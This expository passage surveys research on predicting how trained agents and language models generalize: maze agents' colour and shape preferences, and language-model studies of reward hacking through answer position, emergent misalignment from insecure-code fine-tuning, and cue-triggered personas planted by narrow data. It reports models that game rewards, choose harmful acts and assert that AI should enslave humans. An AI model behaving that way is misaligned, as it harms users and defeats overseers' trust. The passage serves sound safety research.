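Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The maze changed every episode, but the goal object stayed the same throughout a training stage of 3 million steps. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, a different red or black object for each copy, for a total of 108 agents. For a second analysis, they added agents whose training mazes could also contain an unrewarded object, bringing the total to 298.

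An agent trained only on red crosses faces the same ambiguity as the agent in the coin game, because "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. To see what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that none of the goals had, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

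The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. In the larger set of agents, scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices in some mazes therefore predict its choices in others, but this does not show that anyone could have predicted those choices from its training.

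Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mainly made the agent value red more.

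### What the two theories would have predicted

Statistical learning theory could have predicted that an agent that reliably reached the red cross in training would also succeed in new mazes of the same kind. As in the coin game, the bound doesn't cover situations that the generator never produced, such as a choice between a red diamond and a blue cross.

A Bayesian prior based on the length of English descriptions gives no reason to expect an agent to favour shape over colour, because "red" and "cross" are about equally short. Earlier experiments on image-recognition networks had found a bias towards shape, so someone who knew of them would have predicted that shape would be favoured. That prediction would have been right for the red cross but wrong for the red diamond. It would also have been wrong in the experiment by Koch and colleagues, where an agent trained on a yellow gem preferred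 a yellow star to a red gem.

The Bayesian account does better with two goals. A learner that updates on the data from both stages keeps what it learned in the first. If a red diamond and a red cross have both earned reward, "go to red things" explains both rewards, which leaves less reason to value crosses. An exact Bayesian learner would reach the same result whichever goal came first, but when the goals shared a feature, Brown and Young's agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was the second goal than if it was the first.

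### Training as repeated projection

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them:

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1, and the rest are 0.
2. Describe the agent by ten numbers, w. The value of an object to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S is the same for all agents and represents how strongly the network responds to each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another.
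3. Turn values into choices. With objects of value v₁ and v₂, the agent reaches the first with probability e^v₁ / (1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in 100 small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A term with weight τ (tau) keeps some randomness in its choices.
5. Start any second stage from the w that the first stage produced.
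6. Adjust S, τ and the starting value of w until the predicted choices fit the observed ones. S has 55 adjustable entries, so there are 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all agents.

If the training mazes contain only the goal, every step moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and w settles where the goal's value is 1/τ. The settings of w that give the goal this value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it:

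new w = old w + ((1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²) × Sᵀφ

Here v is the goal's value before the stage begins. A second stage projects the result onto the surface for the second goal. The projection changes w only as much as needed, so the agent keeps much of what it valued before. If the first stage has already made the second goal attractive, the agent also has less left to learn.

The table shows how much each feature adds to an object's value, computed by applying this rule to the fitted S and τ with every entry of w starting at zero.

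| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The rule reproduces the main findings, including the effect of order. A cross adds 0.82 if it came first and 0.36 if it came second. But Brown and Young fitted S to data that included such agents, so these are not forecasts.

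### How well the model predicts new kinds of training

As a stricter test, Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers to agents with one training stage and used them to predict the choices of agents with two. They also fitted the numbers to agents trained without an unrewarded object and predicted the choices of agents trained with one. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and a loss of zero means they match exactly.

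| Model | Fitted to all agents | One stage, tested on two | No extra object, tested with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

A model that adds up the values of features can't get below 0.125 on the full data, even with separate values for every agent. The fitted model therefore achieves about 89 percent of the possible improvement over assigning equal probabilities.

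The two right-hand columns are close to real forecasts, since no agent of the kind tested affected the fitted numbers. But the researchers designed the model to capture effects they had already seen in the data, such as confusion between features, so it had some benefit of hindsight. Ignoring the order of the stages reduces accuracy only slightly, so most of the errors a Bayesian would make about order matter little here.

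Brown and Young tested the method with only one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. They modeled an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, and they chose the features themselves. The main limitation is that the method needs off-distribution tests of many similar agents before it can predict how a new one will behave. To use it in the coin game, the designers would first have to watch other agents in levels where the coin is away from the wall.

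### A coin game for language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a close analogue of the coin game for language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always made option A correct, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the trained models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

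A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose answer A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent of the questions right. After training with shuffled answers, the same model chose A 33 percent of the time and got 67 percent right. But larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

A simplicity prior would have predicted the shortcut for every model, because "choose A" is shorter than "solve the problem" in almost any language. Llama 3.1 8B could reach 82 percent accuracy, but it chose A 94 percent of the time and its accuracy fell to 31 percent. This counts against the reply that solving takes few extra bits for a model that already knows how. Mishra and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure a model's susceptibility to the shortcut during training and can't infer it from the model's earlier accuracy.

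Some models clearly kept their mathematical skill. In 19 percent of its test answers, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters worked out the correct number but then chose a wrong option, usually A. The share was 66 percent when a language model judged the answers, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measurement method. The habit of choosing A could also spread beyond mathematics. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the harmful act in 84 percent of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B.

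### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, can have much broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

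They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The share rose to about 50 percent with the later GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

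The effect did not appear in two controls. One trained the model on secure code, and the other used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the model responds to the intention the examples imply. They also found the effect in a model that had never received safety training, so safety training can't be the whole cause.

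Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and doesn't serve a particular goal. Forecasting it still poses the same problem, because the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious in general". A PAC guarantee could have covered the rate of insecure code on new coding requests, but not the model's answers about ruling the world. Bayesian induction would have needed prior odds for the narrow and broad hypotheses. The result surprised researchers, which suggests that few of them had given the broad hypothesis high odds.

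### Why the general solution may come first

After the discovery, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning produces the broad trait. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports the Soligo team's main finding, that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. This fits the idea that the broad trait is the simpler hypothesis, since a model that is malicious everywhere doesn't have to represent when to be malicious. Singular learning theory would also favour a solution that stays good when its parameters change slightly. But comparing the two solutions requires first training a model of each kind, so the comparison helps explain past training and doesn't yet predict the effect of a new data set.

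Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice using several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They hoped that one run would fit the training data as well as the others but be less misaligned elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference, which suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid, although changing the schedule may be a weak way to look for other solutions.

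Another of their results fits the explanation less well. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a website where users vote on answers. Training on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, though the downvoted ones did so more. It is hard to see why good answers would favour "be malicious". A possible reason is that fine-tuning also makes a model forget some of its safety training.

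### Traits that appear only with a cue

A model can also learn a broad trait that depends on a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe an example from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. After training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. When such a question asked for its name, it gave Hitler's 31 percent of the time.

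Bayesian induction accounts for this well. Each answer fits many people, but the 90 answers together fit only Hitler. For a model that already knows his biography, "answer as Hitler" is a much shorter description than a list of 90 answers. The ordinary examples rule out answering as Hitler all the time, so the hypothesis has to include the format as a condition.

Dubiński and colleagues found similar cues when they tested ways of preventing emergent misalignment. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. In others, they mixed insecure code with helpful conversations, or trained on the code first and the conversations afterwards. They also reused the data in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching.

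| Training | Cue in the test question | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | A code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code (GPT-4o) | A code template | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations (GPT-4o) | A code template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
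| Insecure code for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A teaching context | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The result in the last row weakens one of the original controls. The model trained on insecure code for teaching had looked harmless because the test questions didn't mention teaching. Giving an innocent reason for the insecure code reduced the misalignment but did not always remove it.

The first three rows fit a simple Bayesian explanation, in which the harmless examples rule out "be malicious everywhere" and leave "be malicious when the cue is present". Some details do not fit this explanation. On individual questions, adding more insecure code sometimes made misaligned answers less common, and this was not just noise.

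The cues that trigger a learned persona can also be strange. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying, which was meant to explain the odd answers so that the model would not adopt the persona generally. Most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without this instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often worked as a cue too. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but made others call themselves Hitler up to 90 percent of the time, although the training runs differed only in their random seed. A theory based on how simple an instruction's meaning is would not predict that the opposite instruction has the same effect.

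### Is the broad trait really simpler?

The simplicity explanation fits many of these results, but it can fit either broad or narrow generalization unless someone measures the traits' description lengths before fine-tuning. Suppose "be malicious" takes 10 bits to describe and restricting it to code takes another 8. A simplicity prior then makes the broad trait 256 times as probable as the narrow one. If a model learns the narrow trait anyway, one can still say that the restriction took no extra bits for that model.

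The explanation that models learn a general malicious trait seems to imply that the content of the examples should matter more than their format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by rewriting the same harmful advice as code, and misalignment fell by about half on average.

Another experiment tested whether the models share a single malicious trait internally. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction in its internal activity that had been linked to misalignment lowered the share of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised the share to 15.3 percent. If both models shared a single malicious trait, removing it should not have opposite effects.

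Li and colleagues used a different predictor, the distance between the model's internal activity on a test question and on the training questions, measured before fine-tuning. Smaller distances tended to go with more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Measuring distance before fine-tuning makes this partly a forecast. But the researchers reported results for the network layer with the best correlation and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, and both choices make the relationship look stronger. Distance also failed to predict how answers changed when they added random tokens to a question.

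Surface features can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) investigates reports that a few good examples are enough to make a misaligned model behave well again, and attributes most of this effect to differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested and notes that the competing explanations come from different training setups, which makes them hard to test against each other.

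### Forecasts with less hindsight

Some studies predict how a trained model will behave in one domain from its behaviour in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medical advice, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. On this scale, the rates in the two domains lay close to a straight line:

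rate in new domain = α + β × rate in training domain

If α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of the medical questions would give them to about 31 percent of the home repair questions. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of the medical questions would give them to about 50 percent of the home repair questions.

For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The line typically explained 67 percent of the variation for unsafe answers and 94 percent for flattery. It connects the training distribution to a new one, which a PAC guarantee does not do. But that connection is estimated from data on other models, and the forecast requires first training the model and measuring its behaviour in the training domain.

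The line also depends on which layers training updates. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers, unsafe behaviour spread less than when they updated only the first three, and β for home repairs was 0.37 rather than 0.63. Two models that give unsafe medical advice equally often can therefore differ in how often they give unsafe advice about repairs.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would shift a model towards misaligned answers on each question, then fine-tuned the model and measured the actual shift. The calculation predicted which questions would show the largest shifts. However, a calculation for one data set predicted the effect of another nearly as well, so it mostly identified questions on which the model's answers are generally easy to shift.

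In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested predictions made before any training on the fine-tuning data. They wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions covering 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each question asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set would clearly increase how often it chose the misbehaving option in multiple-choice tests. The five most capable models and some of the data sets appeared only in the final test.

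Leading language models forecast misbehaviour about as well as guessing on a test where half of the cases showed it. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 percent. Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into parts. They had a language model rate how consistently the data encouraged each kind of misbehaviour, and they used the highest rating as a measure of how broad the effect would be. A simple statistical model combined the ratings with how often each misbehaviour had emerged in other runs and how often the model being fine-tuned had shown it beforehand.

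This forecaster was right 69.7 percent of the time. Its mean squared error was 0.134 on the full test, where about 22 percent of cases showed the misbehaviour. This is a modest improvement over forecasting 22 percent every time, which would have given an error of about 0.17.

Like Bayesian induction, the forecaster starts from a base rate and adjusts it for the evidence, but it relies almost entirely on the measure of breadth and doesn't use a simplicity prior. That supports part of the broad-trait explanation, since the strongest bad tendency in the data also predicted other kinds of misbehaviour. However, the multiple-choice tests are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

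*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) recorded its predictions about which rules a language model keeps during pretraining, and the thresholds for judging them, before anyone had seen the relevant data. It also listed in advance seven results that would count as refutations, two of which occurred.
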